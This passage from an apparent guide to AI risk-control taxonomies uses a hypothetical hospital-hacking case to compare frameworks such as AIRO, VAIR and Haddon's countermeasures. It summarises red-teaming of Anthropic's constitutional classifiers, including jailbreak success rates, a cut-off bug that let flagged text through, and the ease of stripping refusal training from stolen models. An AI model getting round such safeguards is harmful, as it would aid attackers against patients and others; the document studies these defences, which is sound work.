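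Someone using ISO's definition of risk could reasonably disagree, because one of the company's objectives is presumably to avoid paying damages. If the denial helps the company win a lawsuit, it has modified the risk of paying them. Whether the denial counts as a control therefore depends on whose risk the list is meant to cover. A list that mixes controls that protect the company with controls that protect patients will make the patients look safer than they are.

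A denial can also be true. If the attacker used a different company's model, saying so could send investigators to the right place. But the useful measure in that case is the investigation that established the facts, which already has its own subcategory. It makes sense to keep denials in incident records, where they show that an organisation responded without changing anything, but not in the list of controls.

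### Three smaller catalogues

Eisenberg and colleagues at Credo AI, which develops software for AI governance, wrote the Unified Control Framework for businesses that build or use AI. They started with more than 100 controls and merged the overlapping ones until 41 remained. When they compared the list with Colorado's AI Act, they noticed that the list had no general control for reporting incidents, so they added a 42nd. They link each control to between one and eight of their 50 risk scenarios, and to the legal requirements it helps to meet. A business can therefore start from a risk or a law and find the relevant controls.

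Merging the controls shortens the list but also combines different functions. Eisenberg and colleagues' control for "system usage monitoring and prevention", for instance, covers both noticing misuse and stopping it. The company in the hospital case would have to split this into two controls, because it might notice misuse without stopping it. Eisenberg and colleagues also acknowledge that they don't assess how much any control reduces a risk.

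*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) lists risk sources and measures side by side under topics such as training, evaluation, deployment and cybersecurity, which makes it easy to go from a risk to a measure that might help. For example, it lists failures of critical infrastructure next to the advice to have backup systems that don't rely on AI, such as a mechanical way to lower an aircraft's landing gear. Saeri and colleagues counted 83 measures in the catalogue. It also marks measures that are still experimental, and it is in the public domain so that standards writers can copy from it freely.

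Another strength is that Gipiškis and colleagues treat measures as possible sources of risk. For example, adversarial training, which teaches a model to give correct answers to hostile inputs, can eventually make the model less robust to inputs it hasn't seen. They are less careful about what counts as a source. Their definitions put sources before harms, but they label "damage to critical infrastructure" and the loss of public trust as sources, when both belong later in the chain from source to harm. They present their headings as an aid to searching and say there is "no obvious best way" to organise such a list.

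Google lists 24 controls in six groups: data, infrastructure, model, application, assurance and governance. It specifies whether model creators, model consumers or both can carry out each control. For instance, limiting an AI agent's permissions to the minimum it needs is a task for model consumers, the organisations that build applications on a model. For most controls outside the assurance and governance groups, Google also lists particular risks, such as model theft. These are mainly threats to the AI system and its data, so the controls would help a company protect its model from thieves but would do much less to stop a customer from using the model to attack a hospital.

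### Comparing the five catalogues

| Catalogue | What it classifies | Who acts? | Is function recorded? | Is causal stage recorded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | Actions recommended in 13 documents | Not recorded for each action; mostly developers and deployers | No | No; the categories partly follow the lifecycle |
| Popchanovska and colleagues | Responses mentioned in news articles | Not recorded separately; some categories imply a court or regulator | No | No |
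| Eisenberg and colleagues | Governance controls linked to risks and laws | Yes, in the guidance for each control | No | No |
| Gipiškis and colleagues | Risk sources and measures | Not recorded for each measure; written mainly for providers' safety teams | No, though their definition of a measure mentions identification, mitigation and prevention | Partly; they label sources but don't place measures on a chain |
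| Google | Controls on parts of an AI system and on the organisation around it | Yes: model creators, model consumers or both | No | No |

None of the five catalogues has a separate entry for function. Some control names suggest one ("Threat detection" presumably detects threats), but a reader can't rely on names to find every control that detects.

The catalogues also overlap. The MIT taxonomy draws on 13 documents, including the lists by Eisenberg and colleagues and by Gipiškis and colleagues, and Popchanovska and colleagues then extended that taxonomy. A control that appears in all four may have come from a single original recommendation. Repetition across these catalogues is therefore weak evidence that a control is important, and adding up their totals will count many measures twice.

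### Three entries from one category

The online version of the taxonomy, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How can we reduce the risks of AI?*, gives example controls for each subcategory. These three all come from the Operational Process category:

| MIT entry | In the hospital case | Function | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability evaluations | The company measures how well its model finds software flaws | Evaluate | Source |
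| Automated misuse detection | Software alerts staff when the model seems to be helping a customer with an attack | Detect | Event |
| Critical infrastructure protection measures | The hospital updates its server so that fewer attacks get in | Mitigate | Consequence |

A company could adopt the first two and report strong operational controls without having done anything to stop a break-in. Subcategories have the same problem. MIT's subcategory for model safety engineering includes both techniques that make a model unlearn hazardous knowledge, which act on the source, and filters on a model's inputs and outputs, which act on the event.

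The infrastructure entry is also too vague to classify until someone chooses a specific measure. Updating the server makes a breach less likely, but "protection" could equally mean having paper forms ready, which reduces the impact. The MIT database links each mitigation to its source document, so a team can check the original wording. If that wording is also unclear, the team should write down the exact measure it means and who would carry it out, and split any entry that combines several measures.

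## Sorting controls by function: detect, evaluate, mitigate, eliminate

Once every entry in the list describes one exact measure, the team can give each measure a function. The team can first ask whether the harm would become less likely or less severe if the measure worked perfectly and nobody did anything else. If it would not, the measure can only detect or evaluate. A monitor that alerts the company's staff belongs in this group, because the attack continues until someone reacts. Measures that pass the test, such as retraining the model so that it gets worse at finding flaws, mitigate or eliminate. A more specific question then determines which of the two functions the measure has. In the table, "it" means the link of the chain on which the measure acts.

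| Function | Test question | Hospital case |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Does someone find out that it is present or happening? | Software alerts technicians when patient files become unreadable in bulk |
| Evaluate | Does someone learn how likely or how severe it is? | The company measures how often its model finds real flaws |
| Mitigate | Is it less likely or less severe, but still possible? | The hospital updates its server |
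| Eliminate | Is it impossible within a stated scope? | The hospital takes a scanner off every network, so nobody can attack it remotely |

Detection means finding a particular case, while evaluation means measuring a quantity. The café owner detects a fault when she sees bare copper, and an electrician evaluates it by measuring how much current leaks from the cable. Red teaming can do either. A team that finds one request that gets the model to write a working attack has detected a weakness. If the team tries 100 requests and reports that 40 succeed, it has evaluated the weakness.

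### Control relations in AIRO 1.0

In AIRO, a function is a relation between a control and a link in the chain, so each entry includes both. Golpayegani and colleagues encoded three such relations in version 1.0: `detectsRiskConcept`, `mitigatesRiskConcept` and `eliminatesRiskConcept`. "Risk concept" means a source, a risk (the harmful event), a consequence or an impact. Each relation can point to any of these four, which allows twelve kinds of entry.

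All three are sub-relations of `modifiesRiskConcept`. If someone records that a monitor detects misuse, software that applies sub-relations will infer that the monitor also modifies the misuse. A search for everything that modifies the misuse will then return controls that only detect it.

Vulnerabilities are not risk concepts in AIRO, so although the hospital's server update fixes a vulnerability, the team has to record its effect further along the chain, as mitigation of the breach. If someone links a control to the vulnerability anyway, the software won't necessarily report an error. It will classify the vulnerability as a risk concept, because ontologies of this type use their definitions to draw inferences, not to reject entries. Catching the mistake requires a separate set of checks.

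Two further relations connect controls to each other. `isFollowedByControl` gives their order, and `isPartOfControl` makes one control a component of another.

### How AIRO's definition of a control changed

In version 0.2, Golpayegani and colleagues also defined separate classes for detection, mitigation and elimination controls. An elimination control was one applied to "prevent an event from happening", which is looser than making the event impossible. A mitigation control reduced the likelihood or severity of a risk, consequence or impact, but the definition didn't include sources. The class labelled "Mitigation Control" had the software identifier `PreventionControl`. "Prevention" was therefore associated with both mitigation and elimination, which is a good reason not to use it as the name of a function.

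The definition of a control itself changed several times, as archived copies show:

| Archived copy | Version | A control is a measure that... | Its relations point to |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | 0.2 | "maintains and/or modifies risk" | An event |
| June 2024 | 1.0 | "maintains and/or modifies an event" | An event |
| July 2024 | 1.0 | "detects, mitigates, or eliminates an event" | An event |
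| September 2024 | 1.0 | "maintains and/or modifies risk (and risk concepts)" | A risk concept |

In the earlier copies, the "Event" class included sources, risks and consequences, so the relations always covered the whole chain. The change to "risk concept" mostly made the name more accurate, since a biased dataset, for example, isn't really an event.

The changes to the verbs matter more. In the June 2024 copy, Golpayegani and colleagues kept ISO's "maintains", which covers the fixed schedule for replacing the café's cables. In July they dropped the word, so it is less clear whether the schedule counts as a control. An alarm that nobody answers clearly fits the July wording, but it fits the September wording only if detecting something counts as modifying it.

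The online specification, *AIRO (AI Risk Ontology)*, uses the September wording, but the researchers' 2026 paper uses the three verbs again. A citation of "AIRO 1.0" for the definition of a control should therefore include the date of the copy.

### Where "evaluate" comes from

Neither the 2022 version of AIRO nor AIRO 1.0 has a relation or a class for controls that evaluate. The companion vocabulary doesn't have one either. Golpaygani, Pandit and Lewis, in *VAIR (Vocabulary of AI Risks)*, list 20 types of risk control, but only five belong to a branch named after a function:

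- **Detection:** detection control and bias detection.
- **Mitigation:** mitigation measure, overriding an outcome and reversing an outcome.

The other 15 mostly describe who or what carries out the control, or what kind of measure it is. They include manual controls, user training, logging, security measures and interrupting a system. VAIR has no class for elimination, although AIRO still has a relation for it.

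"Evaluate" as a function of controls is an addition to AIRO's scheme. VAIR uses the word "evaluating" to describe what an AI system is for, as in "evaluating job candidates". The "Evaluation" chapter of *Semantic Frameworks to Support the EU AI Act's Risk Management and Documentation* (Golpayegani, 2025) assesses the thesis's own ontologies and documentation.

Adding evaluation as a separate function is useful because testing and auditing make up the largest subcategory in the MIT taxonomy. If all of these measures counted as detection, a company could appear to have dozens of detectors without being able to notice an attack in progress. One could instead treat a test as slow detection, and VAIR comes close to this, since its bias detection includes looking for bias in datasets and models.

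### Risk evaluation and model evaluation

ISO defines *risk evaluation* as comparing the results of a risk analysis with criteria to decide whether the risk is acceptable. AI developers usually use "evaluation" to mean a test of what a model can do or tends to do.

Suppose the company gives its model 100 practice servers and it finds real flaws in 40 of them. This test is an evaluation in the AI sense, and it could supply the illustrative 0.4 in the hospital chain. The company then calculates that it can expect 3 cases of delayed treatment a year, compares that with its limit of 1, and decides that the risk is too high. ISO calls this comparison *risk evaluation*. The test is closer to what ISO calls *risk analysis*, the work of understanding a risk and determining its level.

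Only testing the model counts as "evaluate". Comparing the risk with a limit is a decision about the whole risk, so it has no single place on the chain and belongs in the record of how the company manages risk. A company that says it has "evaluated the risk" may have tested the model without setting a limit, or compared a guess with a limit without testing anything.

### Finer and coarser vocabularies

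The Data Privacy Vocabulary (DPV) divides controls more finely. A community group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, has worked on it since 2019. The group began with terms for how organisations process personal data. Golpayegani and colleagues describe how it later widened its scope to AI and accepted concepts from AIRO and VAIR. They have found only two studies so far that use AIRO through the DPV.

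The DPV's terms include monitor, interrupt, override, substitute, reverse and transfer. In the hospital case, the company could interrupt the model's service during an attack, override an answer by having a reviewer block it, or substitute a weaker model for customers whose identity it hasn't checked. The hospital could reverse some of the damage by restoring its records. All four actions would usually count as mitigation, so the DPV's terms are more useful to an engineer deciding what to build.

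Transfer needs more care to classify because it can reduce one party's loss without reducing the harm to others. If the hospital insures itself against the cost of an attack, the insurance mitigates the hospital's financial loss because the insurer bears some of it, but the patients wait just as long. A record should therefore specify whose loss the transfer reduces.

The DPV also distinguishes proactive controls from reactive ones. Like "prevention" and "response", these terms are clear only once everyone agrees which event they are relative to. Other DPV terms, such as `AvoidSource` and `AvoidImpact`, combine an action with a stage. This is convenient for a single label, but four functions and four stages would need 16 combined terms, compared with eight separate ones.

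Auditors and security teams often use a coarser scheme with three types of control. *Preventive* controls stop an incident, *detective* controls reveal it, and *corrective* controls limit or repair the damage. Preventive and corrective controls differ mainly in when they act relative to the incident, so the scheme mixes function with stage. It also groups measures that make an attack impossible with those that make it slightly harder.

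The schemes correspond roughly as follows:

| Function | AIRO 1.0 relation | VAIR classes | Closest DPV terms above | Security scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | `detectsRiskConcept` | Detection control, bias detection | Monitor | Detective |
| Evaluate | None | None | Monitor, if it measures size | No clear match |
| Mitigate | `mitigatesRiskConcept` | Mitigation measure, overriding an outcome, reversing an outcome | Interrupt, override, substitute, reverse, transfer | Preventive before the incident, corrective after it |
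| Eliminate | `eliminatesRiskConcept` | None | Avoid or substitute, if no likelihood remains within the scope | Usually preventive |

The table gives only an approximate translation of a list of controls. For example, a security team's "preventive" controls could all be mitigation, or some could be elimination, so someone has to check each one.

IBM Research also reused the AIRO ontology in AI Atlas Nexus (which Golpayegani and colleagues list as Risk Atlas Nexus), a project for cataloguing and managing AI risks. IBM's taxonomy for the project groups risks by where they originate, such as training data, a model's output or the behaviour of AI agents. This grouping helps people find risks, but it doesn't assign functions to controls.

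### Whether detection modifies a risk

AIRO treats detection as a way of modifying risk, and there is a reasonable case for this. Under ISO's definition, a control has to maintain or modify risk, so a detector that did neither wouldn't count as a control. AIRO also defines risk as a state of uncertainty, and an alarm reduces uncertainty by alerting the technicians to an attack they might have missed. By that reasoning, though, a test of the model also modifies risk, and AIRO has no relation for it.

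The bigger problem is that knowing about an attack doesn't help the patients unless somebody acts. Suppose the company's monitor detects 0.9 of attacks, staff act in time on 0.5 of those, and their response stops 0.8 of the attacks they reach in time. With these invented figures, the share of attacks averted is:

0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36

A company that reported only its detection rate would seem to have dealt with 90% of attacks, when 64% still go ahead. It might also spend money on the wrong improvement. A perfect monitor would raise the share of attacks averted from 36% to only 40%, while acting in time on 90% of detected attacks would raise it to about 65%. A more sensitive monitor could even lower the share if extra false alarms slow the staff down. If the monitor detected 95% of attacks but staff acted in time on only 40% of those, the share would fall to about 30%.

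Detection can reduce risk before anyone responds to an alert if criminals know about the monitor and make fewer attempts as a result. This effect probably won't last if they learn that nobody reads the alerts.

VioGén, the Spanish police system, shows the same dependence in a real case. Officers could raise a score, a mitigation of the kind VAIR calls overriding an outcome, but this only helped when they doubted the score. Mostly they didn't, so weak detection limited the mitigation.

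It therefore makes sense to keep detectors on the list of controls but to count them as lowering a risk only when they are paired with a response. In AIRO, `isFollowedByControl` can link a detector to its response. It records only their order, so the team should add who responds, how quickly, and what happens at night or on holidays.

Evaluation similarly reduces risk only if the company acts on the result. Suppose a test has an 80% chance of revealing that a model is good at attacks, the company adds a safeguard in 50% of the cases where it learns this, and the safeguard stops 60% of attacks. On average, the test averts 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24, or 24%, of attacks. If the company has decided to release the model without the safeguard whatever the result, the 50% becomes zero and the test averts no attacks. A test can also increase risk if it misses the model's skill and the company feels safe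 enough to switch off its monitor.

### Controls with two functions

The café's breaker senses leaking current and cuts the power, so it both detects and mitigates. AIRO allows one control to have several relations, and a single entry with two functions is fine for the breaker because the owner buys, tests and replaces it as one device.

If the company's monitor also closes customers' accounts, detection can work even when closure doesn't. The software might recognise an attack correctly but fail to close the account, or a manager might turn off automatic closure after complaints and leave the alerts running. It is therefore better to record two controls, "alert on suspected attack" and "close the account", and link them with `isFollowedByControl`. If the team also wants a name for the combination, it can create a third entry and attach both controls with `isPartOfControl`, as long as it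 doesn't count the combination as a third measure.

The general rule is to split a control if its parts could fail separately, have different owners or need different probabilities. By this rule, the team should almost always split VAIR's "human oversight measure". Its definition covers people who oversee a system to "detect, prevent or minimise risk", and a person who detects a problem may have no authority to stop it.

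### A machine-readable record of Proctify

Golpayegani and colleagues invented Proctify, an exam-monitoring tool, to try out AIRO. It analyses a student's webcam video, including head and eye direction, and raises an alarm if it finds suspicious behaviour, such as looking away from the screen or having someone else in the room. An instructor then decides what to do. The alarm detects possible cheating, which isn't the risk the record describes, and it is part of the harm to a student the system misjudges.

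The printed excerpt lists one risk for Proctify, inaccuracy for people with darker skin, and one control, bias testing. It links both to the system but omits what the control does to the risk. The record below adds that connection, along with an invented consequence, impact and second control. It is written in Turtle, a format that expresses each fact as a subject, a relation and an object. A full file would first define the prefixes `airo:`, for AIRO's terms, and `ex:`, for terms made for the example.

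```
ex:proctify  a  airo:AISystem ;                                     # 1
    airo:hasRisk  ex:inaccuracy_risk_for_darker_skin ;              # 2
    airo:hasRiskControl  ex:bias_testing , ex:instructor_review .   # 3

ex:inaccuracy_risk_for_darker_skin  a  airo:Risk ;                  # 4
    airo:hasConsequence  ex:false_alarm .                           # 5

ex:false_alarm  a  airo:Consequence ;                               # 6
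    airo:hasImpact  ex:unfair_penalty .                             # 7

ex:unfair_penalty  a  airo:Impact .                                 # 8

ex:bias_testing  a  airo:RiskControl ;                              # 9
    ex:evaluatesRiskConcept  ex:inaccuracy_risk_for_darker_skin .   # 10

ex:instructor_review  a  airo:RiskControl ;                         # 11
    airo:detectsRiskConcept  ex:false_alarm ;                       # 12
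    airo:mitigatesRiskConcept  ex:unfair_penalty .                  # 13
```

A semicolon means the next line is about the same subject, and a full stop ends the group. The word `a` means "is a".

| Line | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | Proctify is an AI system. |
| 2 | It has the risk of being inaccurate for people with darker skin. |
| 3 | It has two controls, bias testing and review by an instructor. |
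| 4 | The inaccuracy is a risk, AIRO's term for the harmful event. |
| 5 | Its consequence is a false alarm. |
| 6 | The false alarm is a consequence. |
| 7 | Its impact is an unfair penalty. |
| 8 | The unfair penalty is an impact. |
| 9 | Bias testing is a control. |
| 10 | It evaluates the inaccuracy. AIRO has no such relation, so this one has the prefix `ex:`. |
| 11 | Instructor review is a control. |
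| 12 | It detects false alarms, because the instructor watches the video. |
| 13 | It mitigates unfair penalties, because the instructor can dismiss a false alarm. |

The instructor's review has two functions, which act on different links. If a university wanted to estimate how often instructors spot a false alarm and how often they then dismiss it, it would split the review into two controls.

The university can now ask which links no control mitigates or eliminates. In SPARQL, a language for searching such records that Golpayegani also uses to retrieve information for documentation, the query is:

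```
SELECT ?link WHERE {
    VALUES ?kind { airo:Risk airo:Consequence airo:Impact }
    ?link  a  ?kind .
    FILTER NOT EXISTS {
        ?control  airo:mitigatesRiskConcept|airo:eliminatesRiskConcept  ?link
    }
}
```

Words that begin with a question mark are blanks for the software to fill. The `VALUES` line limits the search to risks, consequences and impacts, and the next line finds every link of those kinds. The `FILTER` block then removes any link that a control mitigates or eliminates. The vertical bar means "or".

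The query returns the inaccuracy and the false alarm. The university measures Proctify's inaccuracy and may catch a false alarm before it leads to a penalty, but it has done nothing to make either less likely, so students with darker skin will still face more interruptions during their exams. Retraining Proctify on a wider range of faces would mitigate the inaccuracy and make false alarms rarer, but the query would still return the false alarm because no control would point to it directly. Each result is therefore a possible gap to investigate.

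If the university replaced the two relations in the `FILTER` block with `modifiesRiskConcept`, and its software applied AIRO's sub-relations, the results would no longer include the false alarm. The instructor's review detects the false alarm, and in AIRO, detecting something counts as modifying it.

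## Placing controls along the chain

Once the team has identified each control's function, it can place the control on a link of the chain by asking what the control changes directly. If the company retrains its model to find fewer flaws, this directly changes the model's skill, so the control acts on the source. Fewer patients will then wait for treatment, but any control that works has this effect, so the final benefit can't determine the link.

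### Haddon's ten countermeasures

Accident researchers placed safety measures by stage long before anyone did so for AI. The best-known early model comes from William Haddon Jr, an American doctor who worked on road safety. His *Energy damage and the Ten Countermeasures Strategies* (1973) put ten ways of reducing losses into a logical sequence. Runyan and Baker explain in *Preventing injuries by understanding energy damage* (2009) that Haddon treated an injury as a transfer of energy, such as heat, electricity or motion, in an amount or at a rate that the body can't withstand. Each strategy interrupts that transfer at a different point. The hospital examples below adapt his strategies to a harm that involves no energy.

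| Strategy | Road traffic | Hospital case | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Prevent the energy from building up | Close a street to cars | Never train the model to find software flaws | Source |
| 2. Reduce the amount | Lower the speed limit | Release a less skilled model | Source |
| 3. Prevent the release | Fit better brakes | Train the model to refuse requests for attacks | Event |
| 4. Slow the release or spread it out | Fit seat belts | Limit how many requests a new customer can make in an hour | Event |
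| 5. Separate the energy from people in space or time | Build pavements | Keep a scanner off the network | Consequence |
| 6. Put up a barrier | Install crash barriers | Put a firewall in front of the server | Consequence |
| 7. Soften the surface of contact | Pad the dashboard | Let each staff account open only a few records | Consequence |
| 8. Strengthen what the energy could damage | Treat brittle bones | Update the server | Consequence |
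| 9. Find the damage quickly and stop it from spreading | Send an ambulance | Disconnect infected computers | Consequence |
| 10. Repair and rehabilitate | Provide physiotherapy | Rebook operations and treat patients who got worse | Impact |

Runyan and Baker point out that most of these strategies are *passive*, meaning they protect people without requiring them to do anything. They argue that passive measures are more likely to succeed than measures that depend on everyone behaving correctly every time. By this reasoning, the hospital should prefer automatic updates to a course that teaches nurses to recognise fake emails, because the updates still work when nurses are tired at the end of a night shift.

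The comparison with energy has a limit, however, because people adapt to controls. A criminal blocked by a firewall will look for another way in, so the company and the hospital have to keep testing their controls, whereas a crash barrier that worked last year will probably work this year. Energy also dissipates in a crash, but a thief can copy a model and use it repeatedly.

### Source: limits on skill, data and access

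A control at the source can reduce the model's dangerous skill, for example by leaving attack code out of its training data or making it unlearn what it has picked up. It can also reduce the number of people who can use that skill. In the hospital chain, having fewer malicious users would bring attempts below 1,000 a year, and a less skilled model would find a real flaw in fewer of those attempts.

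Only someone who holds the model can apply most of these controls. Before release, the company has to know which skill and which customers are dangerous. It can find the dangerous skill by testing, but identifying dangerous customers is much harder. For example, a criminal with a stolen business account will pass an identity check.

These controls also make models less useful to honest customers. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of removing virology knowledge from a model, which may make it less useful to a bioterrorist but also to students and to scientists who fight disease. The conflict is sharper in the hospital case, because a criminal and a security engineer need the same skill.

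*Staged access* is one way to reduce the conflict. A company first releases its model to a small group and widens the group later. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model very good at finding software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), about 50 partners who build or maintain important software got access so that they could repair flaws before attackers had a similar model. In May, the company was still withholding general release because it thought no developer had strong enough safeguards against misuse.

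Staged access fails if the model leaks beyond the small group. Bernardi and colleagues recall that Meta offered its Llama model to researchers on request, and that somebody leaked it online a week later. Staged access also loses its effect when another developer builds an equally capable model, which Anthropic expected many companies to do soon. It therefore mainly gives defenders time, and its benefit depends on how many flaws they repair before that time runs out.

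### Event: refusals, classifiers, approval and limits on tools

The event in the hospital chain is the model giving usable help, which happens in 20% of attempts. A control at this stage has to recognise a harmful request or answer, so somebody must decide in advance what counts as harmful. Both the company and businesses that build products on the model can apply such controls.

*Refusal training* rewards the model for declining certain requests. A *classifier* is a separate model that labels text as harmful or harmless. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, put one classifier on the requests to Anthropic's Claude and another on its answers. The second scores an answer for harmfulness while Claude is still writing it and stops the answer if the score gets too high. To train both, they wrote a "constitution" listing permitted and forbidden kinds of content,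 and had a language model generate examples of each.

They first tested a strict prototype that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They invited 405 people to attack it, about 183 of whom actively took part, and offered up to $15,000 for a method that got answers to ten forbidden questions. The testers spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) and submitted 113 reports. None of the reports described a method that got all ten answers in even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of Claude's ordinary traffic, which would make it useless as a product.

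A later version covered only chemical weapons and was much more practical. Adding classifiers to refusal training cut the success rate of a set of prepared attacks from 86% to under 5%. The share of ordinary conversations refused rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the system took 23.7% more computing. Some of the attacks were of a kind not included in the classifiers' training, but all were fixed in advance, whereas a paid tester would adapt to the system.

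Sharma and colleagues also measured what each part contributed, using a random sample of the testers' attempts on the prototype:

| Safeguards | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | About 16% |
| Refusal training | About 14% |
| Refusal training and a classifier on requests | 2% |
| Refusal training and classifiers on requests and answers | 0.5% |

The first figure is low for a model without safeguards. The researchers think this is because many testers reworded their questions so heavily that the answers contained little of what the original questions asked for. Refusal training added little in this sample, and it let most attacks through in the other test. Both tests used only deliberate attempts to get around the safeguards, so refusal training may still stop people who simply ask.

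Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) then built a successor that needs less computation, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. A *linear probe*, a very small calculation on the model's internal signals as it writes, screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a classifier, which reads each answer together with the request that led to it. The table compares the successor with an older design and two intermediate ones. A "serious weakness" is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

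| System | Serious weaknesses found | Traffic refused | Added computing, compared with the older design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design: separate classifiers for requests and answers | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% | 100% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| A small classifier, then a larger one | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| A probe, then a classifier | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

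The cost saving is convincing, but the gain in protection is less certain because the testers made far fewer attempts on the last system, about 198,000 over 1,736 hours. At the older design's rate, they would have found 3.7 weaknesses in that many attempts. If attempts were independent, there would be about a 12% chance of finding one or none by luck. The systems also guarded different versions of Claude. Expert testers outside the bounty programme found methods that worked across the forbidden questions against the design with two classifiers, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. All the researchers work at Anthropic, which sells the model that the classifiers protect.

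The bigger uncertainty in the hospital case comes from its subject, hacking. Few people have an innocent reason to ask for the production steps of a nerve agent, but security engineers routinely ask about software flaws. A classifier for hacking would therefore probably refuse honest requests more often. Sharma and colleagues saw a milder form of this problem when their classifiers wrongly refused chemistry questions more often than ordinary ones. For cybersecurity, Anthropic has responded with a programme that lets verified security professionals work without some of its safeguards, which moves part of the decision back to checking who the customer is.

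Even when a classifier refuses few requests, most of the refusals affect honest customers. Suppose the company receives 10 million requests a day and its classifier refuses 0.05% of them, or 5,000. The 1,000 malicious attempts a year come to about three a day. If each attempt takes 100 requests, they account for about 270 requests a day, so at least 94% of the refusals affect other customers.

Faults in the surrounding system can also defeat a classifier. One tester of the 2025 prototype seemed to have succeeded completely, but the researchers then found that an error in their own software was delaying the cut-off, letting through up to 128 more tokens, or short pieces of text, after the classifier had flagged an answer.

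*Human approval* puts a person at the same point in the chain as the cut-off. The company could require a reviewer to approve each scan of an outside computer before the model runs it. The reviewer can ask the customer to prove they own the computer, which a classifier can't easily do. But approval is slow, and reviewers who see hundreds of harmless scans tend to stop reading carefully, much as Spanish police officers came to trust VioGén's scores.

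*Limits on tools* can belong to either of the first two stages. If the company removes the model's scanning tool, it acts on the source, because the model no longer has that access. If it keeps the tool but blocks scans of computers that the customer hasn't registered, it acts on the event, because the block takes effect each time someone tries to misuse the tool. Neither limit stops the model from describing an attack for the criminal to carry out himself.

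### Stage and lifecycle phase

Refusal training acts on the event rather than at the source, even though it takes place during training, as data filtering does. It leaves the model's skill intact and changes only what the model does when someone asks for an attack.

| Measure | When the company applies it | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Leave attack code out of the training data | Before training | Source |
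| Train the model to refuse requests for attacks | During training | Event |
| Offer the model only to checked customers | At release | Source |
| Run a classifier on every answer | During use | Event |
| Retrain the released model to find fewer flaws | After release | Source |

The difference matters if someone steals the model. Bernardi and colleagues cite evidence that small teams with a copy of a model can cheaply remove safeguards such as refusal training, which would give a thief the full skill. A company that had recorded refusal training as a source control might wrongly conclude that a stolen copy would be fairly harmless.

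The threat of punishment acts on the source, although its timing makes punishment look like a control on the impact. In the hospital chain, a court sentences the attacker months after the patients have suffered. But Bernardi and colleagues point out that the main effect of punishment is to discourage others from trying, which means fewer malicious users.

### Consequence: patching, separation, rollback and incident response

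After the model has given usable help, a control can still lower the chance of a breach below 0.05 or keep a breach small. The hospital can apply these controls, with help from software suppliers and government agencies. They need to know which machines the hospital has and which flaws those machines contain, but not which model the attacker used or whether he used one.

#### Warnings that lead to repairs

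The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has measured how often organisations act on warnings about vulnerable devices. Its *Cyber Hygiene Helps Organizations Mitigate Ransomware-Related Vulnerabilities* describes a pilot in which the agency scanned internet-connected devices for flaws that ransomware gangs are known to use. During 2023 it sent 1,754 warnings to organisations running devices with these flaws, including 440 to health care. When it scanned the devices again, it found that after 852 of the warnings, or 49%, the owner had *patched* the device (installed an update that repairs the flaw), protected it in some other way or taken it offline.

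Checking with a second scan is much better than asking organisations whether they acted. But the agency reports no comparison group, and some owners would have updated their devices anyway. It also counted repaired devices, so the result doesn't show how many breaches the warnings prevented.

The hospital chain gives a rough idea of how much warnings could help. The attacker has a 0.03 probability of getting in through the old server and a 0.02 probability of getting in through a nurse's password. If half of the hospitals update their servers and the rest do nothing, the average chance of a breach falls by 30%, from about 0.049 to about 0.035. Crediting warnings with the whole drop relies on the generous assumption that they prompted every update.

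#### When finding outpaces fixing

In Project Glasswing, warnings arrived faster than people could act on them. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, which volunteers often maintain. By 22 May 2026, it had reported an estimated 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to the maintainers, who had patched 75. A patch took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked the company to slow down.

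Half a year later, the gap was much wider. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 findings in Anthropic's published records, 217 of them marked "fixed". Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes.

Those numbers make the repairs look rarer than they are. Nobody had yet checked most of the findings or sent them to a maintainer, and some will turn out to be duplicates or harmless. Anthropic's records are also inconsistent. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that the company's dashboard gave 421 patched flaws in September while its detailed list had 202. The list also seems to omit some repairs that others made with the model, since Mozilla alone fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing the model. VulnCheck, where Garrity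 works, sells information about software flaws and so competes for attention with projects like this one. But the security writer Bruce Schneier also complained in June, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that outsiders couldn't check the data.

Anthropic says the limit is now the number of people who can verify, report and repair flaws. Ownership of the code seems to matter too. Businesses that scanned their own code with another Anthropic model patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, without having to persuade a volunteer first. For the hospital, the extra time that staged access provides helps little if nobody has the staff to use it.

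#### How patching fails

A patch protects the hospital only after the hospital installs it, and there are now many more patches to install. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that Microsoft had released more than 5,100 security fixes by mid-November 2026, compared with an average of about 100 a month in 2025. Of roughly 95,000 flaws that received an official number in 2026, only about 200 were on CISA's list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. A hospital with two technicians should start with that list. But CISA adds a flaw only after someone has exploited it, so the list can't protect the first victims.

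Attackers also learn from patches, since comparing the old and new code can reveal the flaw. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reports that Google found at least one operation in which an AI agent turned a new patch into a working attack without human help. A hospital that delays a patch therefore has less time than before to install it safely. Sometimes there is no patch to install. The same review describes a suspected espionage group that exploited a flaw in VMware's server software for more than two months before a fix existed.

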